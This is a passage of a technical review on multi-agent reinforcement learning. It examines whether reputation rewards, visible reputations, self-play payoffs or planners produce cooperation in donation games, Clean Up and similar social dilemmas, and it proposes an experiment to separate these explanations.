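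The potential must also depend on the state, not directly on agents' actions. Reputation qualifies if it is part of the state, even though past actions and other agents' judgements determine its value. LR2's judges change their standards during training, but a bonus based on the recorded reputations would still cancel out.

If the designer revises the potential during training, the same state can have different values at different times. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the earlier proofs to this case. Each bonus has to use the old state's potential from when the agent was there and the new state's potential from when the agent arrives. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this result. It estimates how much each team member has contributed and uses these scores as a changing potential, so that early, inaccurate estimates do not bias the team's objective.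 A reputation that an algorithm keeps re-estimating would pose the same problem. Bahrpeyma warns that modern training methods complicate the timing, for instance when a learner reuses experience stored before a revision.

Recent work also covers rewards that do not have the potential-based form. *ARMS* (2026) proves that, in games without chance events, the Nash equilibria stay the same if an agent's new reward function ranks every possible course of events in the same order as the old one, for any fixed policies of the other agents. LR2 does not meet this condition when it produces a stag hunt, because it then ranks cooperating with a cooperator above exploiting one, which reverses the original order.

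### Same equilibria, different learning

Shaping that does not change the equilibria can still affect which one the agents reach. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial estimates are higher by the potential of each state. Rewarding changes in reputation therefore amounts to giving the agent an initial belief that a good reputation is valuable. A single learner eventually corrects a mistaken belief if it explores enough, but in a group the belief also changes what the other agents experience while they learn.

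Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a game where the first of two agents could choose a safe reward of 9 for both. If it took the risk instead, both gained 10 when their next actions matched and lost 10 when they did not. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the reward of 10 in 72 of 100 repetitions. They always did so with a potential that favoured coordination, and never with one that favoured mismatched actions. With the second potential, they settled on the safe reward rather than on mismatching, which was not an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when the researchers gave them a direct bonus of 30 for it.

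Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested potential-based shaping in a repeated game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their agents remembered both players' last moves, so direct reciprocity could make cooperation an equilibrium even without shaping. They based the potential on Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. In 1,000 runs against an ordinary Q-learner, shaping mainly improved the worst results. At the 25th percentile, the average payoff rose from 1.51 to 2.25, while the median stayed at about 2.8.

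Against an opponent that always cooperated, the shaped agent learned to defect and scored 3.97 per round, the same as an unshaped one. Its designers had encouraged it to try cooperating, but they had not rewarded it for cooperating when defecting scored higher.

A reward for changes in reputation should work the same way. In a donation game where nobody discriminates, it cannot make cooperation an equilibrium, however large λ is. Where enough agents discriminate, it could help a learner discover that a good reputation is beneficial. A rise in cooperation would still need checking, because it could be the mistaken cooperation that Geng and colleagues found among optimistic learners.

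## Is it the information or the payment?

If enough agents treat others according to their reputations, an agent that learns only from its game payoff does best by protecting its own reputation. Researchers disagree about whether learners will reach that point unless the designer also rewards them for their reputations.

### Reputations that agents can only see

An early test had discouraging results. Anastassacos and colleagues had ten Q-learners play a donation game, in which both partners decide at once whether to help, for 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each. A central judge applied stern judging to everyone, and the agents learned only from their payoffs. Cooperation reached only about 40% when b was ten times c. When b was five times c, it was hardly higher than in a control where the judge called everyone bad whatever they did. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy others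 who earn more, predict 70% to 75% cooperation with the same rule, the same population size and b = 5c.

Lin and colleagues take the result to show that cooperation could not arise from scratch without fixed cooperative agents or an extra reward. Later experiments suggest that this limit was specific to those learners. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) trained 50 Q-learners, split into groups of 45 and five, on unmodified payoffs. With b = 10c, stern judging and its close variants produced almost as much cooperation as theory predicts, but several other assessment rules that should have worked in theory did not. Chiva Gil, whose 500 agents also cooperated under stern judging, attributes the better results to the learning algorithm and to what the agents observe. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents that began as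 defectors learned each of eight well-known cooperative policies under its matching assessment rule.

Whether an agent can see its own reputation may be part of the explanation. A Q-learner that sees its own reputation can learn that a good one is better than a bad one, and it will value the actions that earn it. If it sees only its partner's reputation, its next observation does not depend on whether its last action earned praise or blame. The benefit of a good reputation arrives with the next reward, which the agent credits to its next action, so defecting still appears better by c.

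Chiva Gil's agents saw both their own reputation and their opponent's. Anastassacos and colleagues define policies that depend on both, but write that the learners observed their opponents' reputations. If the learners saw nothing else, their failure is unsurprising, but it is hard to explain why they learned to discriminate in other runs. Smit and Santos's agents did not see their own reputations either, but their learning rule credits any donation an agent receives to that agent's last decision as a donor. The link between a good deed and its return is therefore built in, though the return still depends on how other agents respond.

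Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, obtained cooperation in a harsher game than the one in which the 2021 learners failed. Two players each hold four coins and can put them in a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. A player who contributes gets three coins back and gives the other player three, so this is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Q-learners quickly learned to cooperate under stern judging with visible reputations, but defected without reputations.

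However, each pair in this experiment played 200 rounds in a row. A partner's reputation therefore mostly reflected how it had just treated the player now seeing that reputation, and agents could use it for direct reciprocity. The experiment shows that information can be enough to sustain cooperation, but it doesn't show that third parties have to act on that information.

### Adding agents that already discriminate

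Anastassacos and colleagues also replaced some of the learners with fixed reciprocators, programmed to help partners with good reputations and refuse the rest. With b = 5c, cooperation rose suddenly once reciprocators made up 20% of the population. The threshold was the same in populations of other sizes. The remaining learners learned the reciprocators' policy rather than helping everyone, because under stern judging an agent that helps bad partners loses its good reputation.

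This threshold is what we would expect from the payoffs. Without a reputation reward, helping a good partner is worthwhile when γqb exceeds c. If all the other learners defect, q is the chance of meeting a reciprocator. With γ = 0.99 and b = 5c, q must exceed 20.2%. In a population of ten, an agent meets a single reciprocator in one of nine encounters (11%) and either of two reciprocators in two of nine (22%), so at least two are needed. If b were ten times c, the required q should fall to about 10%.

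This is good evidence that learners respond to the consequences of a reputation. Adding reciprocators did not help in the control where everyone always had a bad reputation, and where the reciprocators would therefore have refused everyone. But the designers programmed the responses that make a good reputation valuable, so the result does not explain how a population would come to discriminate on its own. The same limit applies to the Reciprocity Gradient experiments with programmed opponents.

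Smit and Santos used a weaker form of help, starting some agents with Q-values that favoured discrimination. When b was smaller relative to c, the population's chance of cooperating depended on how many agents started this way. Those agents kept learning and could have abandoned discrimination if it had not earned enough reward. The starting Q-values helped the population reach an outcome that the payoffs could already sustain, so they did not build in the result.

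A designer can also fix part of the policy for every agent. Geng and colleagues did this in their simulation of image scoring, where 100 agents always refused bad partners and learned only whether to help good ones. The agents moved from universal defection to discrimination. Within this restricted set of policies, discrimination is stable if γ times the chance of seeing a partner's reputation exceeds c/b.

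The restriction matters because image scoring gives agents no reason to refuse bad partners. By fixing this half of the policy, the designers prevented learners from abandoning it. In Chiva Gil's experiment, where agents had to learn both halves, cooperation collapsed under image scoring.

### Paying agents for how they would treat themselves

Anastassacos and colleagues' other remedy was an extra reward for how well an agent's policy would do against a copy of itself. The reward is

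(1 − w) × game payoff + w × self-play payoff

where w is the weight on the self-play reward. In the imaginary encounter, the agent faces a partner with its own policy and its own reputation. Its moves there do not affect its reputation.

Suppose that everyone else ignores reputations. An agent that always cooperates loses c in each real encounter compared with one that always defects, but gains b − c in each imaginary one. The difference in their training rewards is

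w(b − c) − (1 − w)c = wb − c

Always cooperating therefore earns more than always defecting when w exceeds c/b, whatever the other agents do. With b = 5c, the threshold is 0.2. Above it, the reward builds in cooperation without reference to anyone's reputation.

It is unclear which weights the experiments used. The published formula puts its weight on the game payoff, so a weight of 1 would mean no self-play reward at all. But the text describes 1 as the maximum level of introspection, and gives the best value as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another. Depending on the reading, the best weight on the self-play reward, w, was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Cooperation was built in at the three higher values, and at 0.2 cooperating and defecting earn the same.

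Cooperation under this reward peaked at about 75% because the agents split over what the reputation labels meant. Nearly 90% of them learned policies that depended on reputation, but some helped only good partners and others helped only bad ones. Under stern judging, agents that help only good partners always have a good reputation, and agents that help only bad partners always have a bad one. Each would help a copy of itself, so the self-play reward favours both policies equally, but agents with different policies refuse each other. If 85% of a population followed one policy and 15% followed the other, about 75% of encounters would be cooperative (0.85² + 0.15²).

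Combining the two remedies worked better than either alone. With 5% reciprocators and a weight of 0.6, cooperation reached at least 90%. On either reading of the weight, w was above the threshold, so the reward built in cooperation. There were too few reciprocators for their donations alone to make a good reputation worthwhile, so they probably helped mainly by settling which label deserved help.

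A reward can build in cooperation without ensuring that agents learn it. Orzan and colleagues tested the same self-play reward without reputations, at w = 0.9, far above their game's threshold of one third, and their Q-learners cooperated only 51% of the time. The agent's imaginary move comes from its general policy and may differ from the move it just made, so the self-play payoff is a poor guide to whether that move was good.

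Orzan and colleagues also compared information and payment when agents misjudged how much the pot would grow. These agents used neural networks. Their cooperation rates in the game above were:

| | No self-play reward | Self-play reward |
|---|---|---|
| No reputations | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Visible reputations | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The payment had the larger effect, and adding reputations to it made little difference. But the payment also encouraged harmful cooperation. In a game where the pot shrank by half, so that everyone did better by keeping their coins, the self-play reward raised contributions from 9% to 31%. Visible reputations made no significant difference there, though the designers had switched off the assessment rule for that game.

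### LR2 with and without the payment

Ren and colleagues made the most direct comparison for a reward based on reputation itself. They trained a baseline without reputations, a version in which agents saw reputations but learned from their ordinary payoffs (β = 1), and the full LR2 method. With R = 1 and P = 0, the cooperation rates were:

| Game | T | S | Baseline | Reputation visible | Reputation visible and in the reward |
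|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, mild | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, harsher | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Stag hunt | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag hunt | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Snowdrift | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Snowdrift | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In the snowdrift game, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so some cooperation is in an agent's own interest.

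In five of the six games, visible reputations accounted for nearly all the improvement over the baseline, and the payment added at most five percentage points. This supports the critics' view that agents can learn to use reputations without a reward for having good ones. The mild Prisoner's Dilemma is the most important case because 95% of actions were cooperative even though defecting always gives a higher immediate payoff.

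Results from the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma support building in a reputation reward. Visible reputations made no difference there, but the reward raised cooperation from zero to 98%. Ren and colleagues conclude that reshaping the reward is crucial when the dilemma is severe. This fits the results but does not show that reputation sustains cooperation in severe dilemmas, because the added reward can make the dilemma less severe. In the stag hunts, which resemble the game that LR2 agents learn from, visible reputations were enough without the added reward.

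The comparison isolates the effect of information less cleanly than the column headings suggest. The baseline agents also had some information about past conduct, because they saw their neighbours' previous actions. Reputations gave the other agents a longer record and showed them their own standing. The agents also kept the same four neighbours, so the 95% result could depend on direct reciprocity, as in Orzan and colleagues' experiment.

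Removing the payment may also have made the reputations less informative. LR2's judges learn from the effect of their marks on their neighbours' rewards, and when β = 1 there is no such effect. Ren and colleagues write that agents in these runs still trained a judging policy, but do not explain what it learned from. The failure in the harsher game could mean that good information was not enough, or that the agents had poor information. Repeating the run with a fixed assessment rule would help distinguish the two.

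The comparison also lacks a run in which reputation affects the reward but agents cannot see it. For the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, the results so far are:

| | Ordinary reward | Reward rescaled by reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation hidden | 0.00 | not tested |
| Reputation visible | 0.00 | 0.98 |

If agents in the missing run cooperated about 98% of the time, the payment would be enough to produce cooperation without agents responding to reputations. If they mostly defected, the payment would work only in combination with the information. The existing results are compatible with either outcome.

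The experiment by Du and colleagues is the nearest substitute, because reputation reached their agents only through the reward and still raised cooperation. They attribute the increase partly to network reciprocity, in which cooperators benefit from being next to one another. Clusters of cooperators did grow, though they were less compact than in models where agents imitate their neighbours. The experiment shows that a reputation reward can raise cooperation even when agents have no information about reputations. The result may not hold in LR2, because Du and colleagues' reward function rewards an agent for cooperating even among defectors, while LR2's does not.

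### Who gives reputation its meaning?

In most of the experiments where agents learn from their payoffs alone, a designer still chooses the assessment rule. The rule determines whether a cooperative outcome can be stable, and researchers choose it knowing which rules have worked before. This does not build in cooperation, since defecting remains the best policy if nobody responds to reputations. An experiment with a fixed rule can show that agents learn to use reputations, but not how they would come to agree on which behavior deserves a good one.

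Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether learners could develop a rule themselves. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent judged both players, and judges received no reward for judging well. Without help, the agents soon learned to defect against everyone, so reputations had no effect on behaviour and judges had nothing to learn from. Making half the population fixed reciprocators raised cooperation among the learners to only 30%. Adding the self-play reward raised it to 80%.

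In the successful design, the learners settled on image scoring about 75% of the time and helped only partners with good reputations. But half the population already helped anyone with a good reputation, and the self-play reward made cooperation worthwhile in any case. The designers had therefore supplied both a use for reputations and a reason to cooperate, so the learners had to discover only which actions should earn a good reputation.

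LR2's judges had no fixed reciprocators to guide them, and neither did COOPER's. Ren and colleagues compared LR2's learned judgements with four fixed rules:

| Source of reputations | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2's judges | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Shunning | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
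| Stern judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under shunning, an agent earns a good reputation only by helping a partner who has one. Ren and colleagues write in their main text that fixed rules "do not foster cooperation", which is hard to reconcile with 80% cooperation under image scoring.

The LR2 paper does not state whether the agents judged by fixed rules also had their rewards rescaled, but they probably did. Cooperation under image scoring is within five percentage points of LR2's at all four temptation payoffs, and falls in the same way as the temptation rises. This similarity would be surprising if only the LR2 agents had their rewards rescaled. Also, agents that saw learned reputations but did not have their rewards rescaled never cooperated in the similar game with T = 1.3 and S = −0.3.

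If the fixed-rule agents did have the payment, learning to judge added very little to cooperation in these games. A designer could have achieved almost the same result with image scoring. Learned judgements would matter more where the designer does not know which actions are cooperative.

In Chiva Gil's experiment, where agents received no reward for their reputations, the ranking was reversed: stern judging worked and image scoring failed. This is probably because the rules differ in how well they work as information and as a basis for reward. Stern judging protects the reputations of agents that refuse to help those with bad reputations, whereas image scoring ties the reward directly to cooperation.

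Stern judging is a particularly bad basis for rewards on the grid because an LR2 agent chooses one action for all four neighbours. If two of them are good and two are bad, the agent earns two good marks and two bad ones whether it cooperates or defects. Its reputation is the same either way, so the rescaled reward doesn't reduce the temptation to defect. If three neighbours are bad, defecting earns the better reputation. Stern judging's failure on the grid is therefore not evidence against it in settings where agents can choose a separate action for each partner. But the success of image scoring suggests that LR2 relies more on rewarding agents for good reputations than on agents refusing to help those with bad ones.

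### Measuring discrimination

Cooperation rates alone cannot show whether agents act on reputations. A more direct measure is

discrimination = cooperation rate with good partners − cooperation rate with bad partners

The score is 1 for an agent that helps only good partners, −1 for one that helps only bad partners, and 0 for one that treats everyone alike, such as an agent that always cooperates or always defects. Exploration lowers the maximum score. A Q-learner that picks a random action 10% of the time would at best help good partners 95% of the time and bad ones 5%, for a score of 0.9.

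*SODE* (2026) applies a similar measure, which it calls the reputation gradient, to agents built on language models. The gradient compares how often an agent cooperates with strangers of high and low reputation. Each encounter lasts a single round, so direct reciprocity cannot affect the result.

Researchers should calculate the measure for each agent before averaging. In a population split equally between agents that help only good partners and agents that help only bad ones, the average is zero, the same as if everyone ignored reputation. The self-play experiments produced both types of agent. The measure also requires enough partners of both sorts, and a successful population may contain very few with bad reputations.

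For LR2, one could compare how often an agent cooperates when most of its neighbours have good reputations and when most have bad ones. Ren and colleagues do not report this comparison. More cooperation in the first case would show that agents used the information, but not that they were rewarding good conduct. Once the payment has turned the game into a stag hunt, an agent does best to cooperate with neighbours who are likely to cooperate, and a good reputation helps to identify them, so the agent would discriminate even if its own reputation did not affect how others treated it. In an unmodified Prisoner's Dilemma, expecting a neighbour to cooperate gives an agent no immediate reason to cooperate, so discrimination there is better evidence of reciprocity.

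## Does cooperation last without the reward?

If agents have learned to discriminate by the end of training, they may keep cooperating after the designer withdraws the reputation reward. The reward would then have been a temporary aid that helped them find an outcome their own payoffs can sustain. If they go back to defecting, their cooperation still depended on the reward.

Researchers can test whether cooperation lasts by removing the reward and letting the agents continue to learn. The agents must keep learning because a reward affects what they do only by affecting what they learn. If their policies are frozen, they will act as before even with the reward set to zero.

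### Switching off a reward

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, ran this test in three simple games. Two agents learned how often to cooperate while a planner, a separate learning program, observed their actions and gave them bonuses and fines. The agents had no memory and no reputations. After 4,000 rounds, the researchers switched off the planner and let the agents learn for another 4,000. The rates of mutual cooperation were:

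| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner at any time | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner active | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching off the planner | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is stable without help, so the planner only had to get the agents to start cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the planner kept the agents cooperating. The snowdrift results varied widely between runs. In that game, an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, but its partner then does best to keep cooperating.

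Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not collapse completely. The two agents' combined payoff averaged 2.60, compared with 2 when both defect, which implies that one agent still cooperated while the other defected in about three rounds out of ten. Learners of this kind change slowly when they are nearly certain of their choice. One that cooperates 99% of the time responds about 25 times more weakly to the same incentive than one that cooperates half the time. In a short follow-up, slow unlearning could therefore look like lasting cooperation.

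Visible reputations could give agents a reason to keep cooperating that Baumann and colleagues' agents lacked. In the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, agents do better by cooperating, even without a bonus, if more than 22% of the others discriminate, meaning they help good partners and refuse bad ones. Whether enough agents discriminate when the bonus ends depends on the assessment rule. Under image scoring, a bonus larger than c teaches agents to help everyone, so nobody discriminates and cooperation should collapse once the bonus ends. Under stern judging, the same bonus teaches agents to discriminate. An agent that refuses a good partner after the bonus ends saves 1 but loses a later benefit worth 4.5, so cooperation should last. Reputation can therefore sustain cooperation that was originally built in by a bonus.

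A collapse in cooperation would be harder to interpret. Suppose the bonus was 0.5 and 15% of agents discriminate. Their responses are worth 0.9 × 0.15 × 5 = 0.675, which is more than the bonus but less than c. Agents then gain by cooperating only while the bonus lasts, even though other agents supplied more than half of the incentive.

### A small penalty can still deter

Hughes and colleagues argue that the reputation penalties in their Clean Up model mainly help agents discover cleaning. By the end of training, the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples. The researchers interpret the penalties as "nudging the learning dynamics" towards policies the population would not otherwise have explored, and conclude that the agents do not have a pure taste for altruism.

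The paper's statistical test is weak evidence that the penalties were small. It shows that agents received less reward from the reputation term than from the game, which is unsurprising because the reputation term is a penalty and the game reward is usually positive. But the paper also reports that the penalties were much smaller than the game rewards in absolute size, and there is no particular reason to doubt this.

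They are also right that the agents do not get their positive rewards from the reputation term. This was certain before training began, because the term is never positive, so an agent can earn a positive reward only by eating apples.

The agents might still stop cleaning if the penalties were removed. Agents rarely incur a penalty that deters them, because they avoid the behaviour it punishes. Suppose the designer of a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 adds a fine of 2 for refusing to donate. Every agent then does best to donate. If each agent refuses by accident 1% of the time, it loses an average of 0.02 per round to fines, about half a percent of the 3.96 it earns from the game. Yet without the fine, an agent would gain 1 by refusing.

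The Clean Up penalties work in the same way. They are zero whenever all five agents have the same cleaning score, whether they clean a lot or not at all. If each agent cleans in one step out of ten, evenly spread, their scores settle near 3.3 and the penalties are negligible. If one agent then stops cleaning, its score falls almost to zero within about 100 steps, while the group average falls only to about 2.7. Its penalty approaches 7.2 per step, in score units. The game itself gives agents a reason to stop cleaning. For each step that human players cleaned above their group's average, they tended to collect about one apple fewer than the group's average.

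Once the agents in Baumann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma were cooperating, the planner stopped rewarding cooperation and threatened to punish defection instead. Its payments shrank towards zero as defection became rare, but cooperation still collapsed without the planner.

Hughes and colleagues' claim about discovery has better support. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used a seven-player version of Clean Up. They first taught a single agent to clean and harvest, then gradually added players, with each agent rewarded only for its own apples. In one recorded run, three of the seven agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared, and returned only after they had stopped growing. Some cleaning is evidently in an agent's own interest once it knows how to clean.

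These agents still cleaned too little for the good of the group. Willis and colleagues next made each agent keep only a share of its reward and divide the rest equally among the other six, lowering the share in steps. The group's total reward rose from 3,646 when agents kept 33% to 4,173 at 29% and 4,613 at 25%, and it did not improve at lower shares. At 25%, an agent gets half as much reward from another agent's apple as from its own.

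If Hughes and colleagues removed the penalties from their trained agents and continued training, cleaning would probably decline but not disappear. The human scores suggested that some cleaning is in a player's own interest, which makes the game more like snowdrift than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hughes and colleagues did not run this test, and kept the penalties throughout training. They could settle the matter by training some copies of the agents further with both penalty weights at zero and others with the penalties unchanged.

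A designer might also be able to reduce a reward that cannot safely be removed. Willis and colleagues moved only from selfishness towards sharing, so they did not test how little sharing would preserve existing cooperation. But agents that had never played in a group began cooperating with slightly less sharing than selfish groups needed. Established cooperation may likewise survive on a weaker reward than the one that created it.

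### LR2 among agents without the reward

Ren and colleagues did not withdraw the reward from trained LR2 agents. They did run populations in which some agents followed the environment reward alone, with these cooperation rates:

| Agents without the reputation reward | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
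| 30% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Defection by the unrewarded agents explains only a small part of the fall in cooperation. If the LR2 agents had kept cooperating as before, the overall rate at T = 1.30 would have been at least 0.74 with 10% unrewarded agents and 0.57 with 30%. The LR2 agents must therefore have cooperated much less too, although their reward formula had not changed.

One explanation is that cooperation depended on every agent having the reward. LR2's reward favours cooperation only if enough neighbours cooperate, and at T = 1.30 an agent needs three of its four neighbours to do so. If unrewarded agents are scattered at random and make up 10% of the population, about 5% of agents have at least two unrewarded neighbours. If they make up 30%, about 35% of agents do. If those neighbours defect, the agent does best to defect too. Defection can then spread, because two diagonally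 adjacent defectors share two neighbours, each of which now has two defecting neighbours.

Reciprocity could also break down when defectors enter, because agents that cooperate to be treated well have less reason to do so if some partners will defect whatever they do. LR2 agents are especially vulnerable because they cannot stop cooperating with a defector without also defecting against neighbours who cooperate. The unrewarded agents may also have disrupted the reputations, but Ren and colleagues do not state whether these agents continued to judge their neighbours.

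Reporting figures separately for the two types of agent would help distinguish the explanations. Agents without a reputation reward have no reason to cooperate except the way others treat them. If reciprocity made a good reputation worthwhile, they should have learned to cooperate too, as Anastassacos and colleagues' learners did once a fifth of the population were reciprocators. If they defected and earned more from the game than the LR2 agents around them, other agents' responses were too weak to sustain cooperation. The published averages fit either case. A cooperation rate of 0.35, for example, could mean that LR2 agents cooperated 39% of the time and the others never did.

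The test would be most informative in a game where some cooperation survives. With 30% unrewarded agents, everyone defected at all four temptation payoffs, so a good reputation could not have earned anyone better treatment. The milder game with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1 would be a better choice because visible reputations were enough for cooperation there without the reward. Adding unrewarded agents who can see reputations should therefore reduce cooperation only slightly.

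### Taking away the preferences at test time

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents with a changing reward and then tested them in the original game. At the start of each training episode, the program divided the agents into random groups whose members shared their rewards in random proportions. Each agent received only a noisy estimate of who shared with whom, and was told how noisy it was. An agent that could not tell whether another agent shared rewards with it had to judge from the other's behavior.

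Baker tested the agents with the sharing and the uncertainty set to zero. In one design, three agents took turns playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs while the third watched, with payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. To test for indirect reciprocity, Baker made an agent sit out until the last round, when it played a programmed agent that it had only watched. The trained agents usually cooperated with a partner that had always cooperated and defected against one that had always defected. Direct reciprocity cannot explain this, because the two had never played each other before. Agents trained only on their own payoffs, or with shared rewards but no uncertainty, never learned to do it.

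A second test gave weaker results. Agents first played with a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play a constant defector, and finally played both. They cooperated more with the cooperative partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from perfectly. The result also required training in which agents sometimes met older versions of one another's policies.

Baker tested the agents with their policies fixed, so the tests show what the agents had learned but not whether they would keep it. About a third of the three-player training episodes involved no sharing, but the agents were almost never certain of this. Their behaviour in the tests could be a habit from episodes where a partner might have been a friend, and further training on their own payoffs might have removed it.

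The habit could also survive, because the payoffs allow it. In the two-player version of the game, future rounds are discounted as they would be with γ = 0.9. If an agent defects and its partner never cooperates again, the agent gains 2 once but loses 18 over the later rounds. Self-interested agents that reciprocate therefore have no reason to stop. Baker's method may have been a temporary aid of the kind Hughes and colleagues describe, but confirming this would require training the agents further without the shared rewards.

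### Would agents acquire the motive themselves?

If a cooperative motive benefited the agents that had it, evolution could produce and preserve it without a designer. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using Clean Up and a harvesting game where apples stop regrowing if players pick too many. They added the output of a small neural network to each agent's reward. The network's input was how much every player had recently earned. Agents learned from the combined reward, while an evolutionary algorithm copied the more successful networks on a slower timescale, with small random changes.

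When the algorithm selected each network by its own agent's game score and grouped agents at random, no useful motive evolved in Clean Up. The groups scored about zero in total, the same as groups without the added networks. In the harvesting game, they did only moderately better than the baseline.

The result changed in another design, where all five players in an episode used the same reward network and the algorithm selected networks by the group's total score. It still selected the rest of each agent by that agent's own score. These groups did about as well as groups with a reward that researchers had designed by hand. But selecting networks by the group's total still builds in a preference for cooperation, through the rule for copying networks instead of the reward itself.

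The evolved motives concerned other agents' earnings, not reputation. Wang and colleagues interpret the motive that evolved in Clean Up as finding it rewarding when others are rewarded. A desire for a good reputation might do better under individual selection, because a good reputation can benefit the agent that has it. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that donates to keep its reputation earns more than one that never donates if over 20% of the others discriminate. Below that share, selection would disfavor the motive.

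When a good reputation does benefit an agent, the motive to seek one could make learning easier. Wang and colleagues argue that evolution can turn a long-delayed benefit into an immediate reward, which is easier to learn from. This would help with the delayed return on a good deed, which Lin and colleagues identify as the main obstacle to learning from unmodified payoffs.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to testing whether a good record can favour such a motive. In Clean Up, they ranked agents by how many steps each had spent cleaning in its last episode, and grouped agents of similar rank. Cooperative motives then evolved and groups earned high scores, even though the algorithm selected each network by its own agent's score. The agents needed both the ranking and the added networks, since ranking alone did no better than the baseline.

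The ranking worked much like a reputation system, because it grouped agents that had cleaned a lot with each other. Cleaning therefore earned an agent a place in a better group, a benefit that competitive altruism predicts and that Hughes and colleagues' model leaves out. But the designers ran the ranking, so no agent had to learn to prefer partners with good records. If the designers had stopped using it, selection would probably have favoured selfish motives again, as it did when they grouped agents at random.

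## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers usually find out what produced a result through an ablation, which means removing one component and running the experiment again. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviews 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and recommends ablations for finding the true source of an improvement. Roughly 40% of the reviewed papers from 2021 had none.

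An ablation isn't enough to explain the effect of a reputation reward, because removing it takes away a reward for cooperating, the link between that reward and other agents' judgements, and some extra reward in every round. If cooperation falls, any of these losses could be the reason. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, call a result an artefact if it comes from an assumption that the modellers wrongly thought unimportant. One of their examples is a model whose result appears on a grid of squares but not on a grid of hexagons. In a reputation experiment, the designer may think that reputation is essential and the size of the reward is a detail, when the size of the reward produces the cooperation.

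The experiment proposed below replaces the reputation reward with other rewards that share some of its features but not others. Nobody has run it, and its predictions come from arithmetic.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about people. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, found practically no successful empirical applications in more than 30 years of simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities* argues that such models can at best prove that something is possible. Proving that would still be progress on the mechanism claim, which concerns learners and not people.

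### The game and the size of the reward

One hundred agents play the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9. In each round, every agent decides whether to help one random partner, and a different random agent decides whether to help it. Agents cannot recognise one another, which rules out the direct reciprocity that complicates the results for COOPER and LR2. A central judge applies stern judging and gets one judgement in 100 wrong.

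Fifteen agents follow a fixed discriminating policy, and the other 85 are Q-learners. Each learner sees its own reputation and a good or bad label for its partner. Before the experiment starts, the learners train without reputations until they defect. Every condition starts with copies of the resulting populations.

As before, a learner benefits from cooperating when λ + γqb exceeds c. A learner meets a programmed discriminator in 15 of 99 encounters, so the discriminators' responses are initially worth about 0.68 to an agent with a good reputation. The next table shows what a learner gains by helping a good partner instead of refusing.

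| Reputation reward, λ | Share of discriminators needed | Gain with 15 discriminators | Gain if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | −0.32 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.18 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 | none | 1.18 | 0.50 |

At λ = 0.5, neither the reward nor the other agents' responses would make cooperation worthwhile alone, but together they do. If the learners cooperate, and stop when others no longer respond to their reputations, those responses must have mattered. At λ = 1.5, a learner gains by cooperating whether or not others respond to its reputation, so a high cooperation rate fits both explanations, however many times researchers repeat the run.

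Researchers could also measure how much the responses are worth by training separate populations at many values of λ. Learners should begin to cooperate at about λ = 0.32 if others respond to their reputations, and at about λ = 1 if nobody does. The difference between the two thresholds is the value of the responses, in the same units as the reward.

### Hiding reputations without changing the reward

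Half the conditions must prevent agents from responding to one another's reputations. Hiding the labels would also disrupt the reward, because under stern judging the action that earns a donor a good reputation depends on whether its partner is good or bad. If half the partners are good and the donor can't tell which, helping and refusing are equally likely to earn the reward. Cooperation would collapse, but this would not show that agents' responses to reputation had sustained it.

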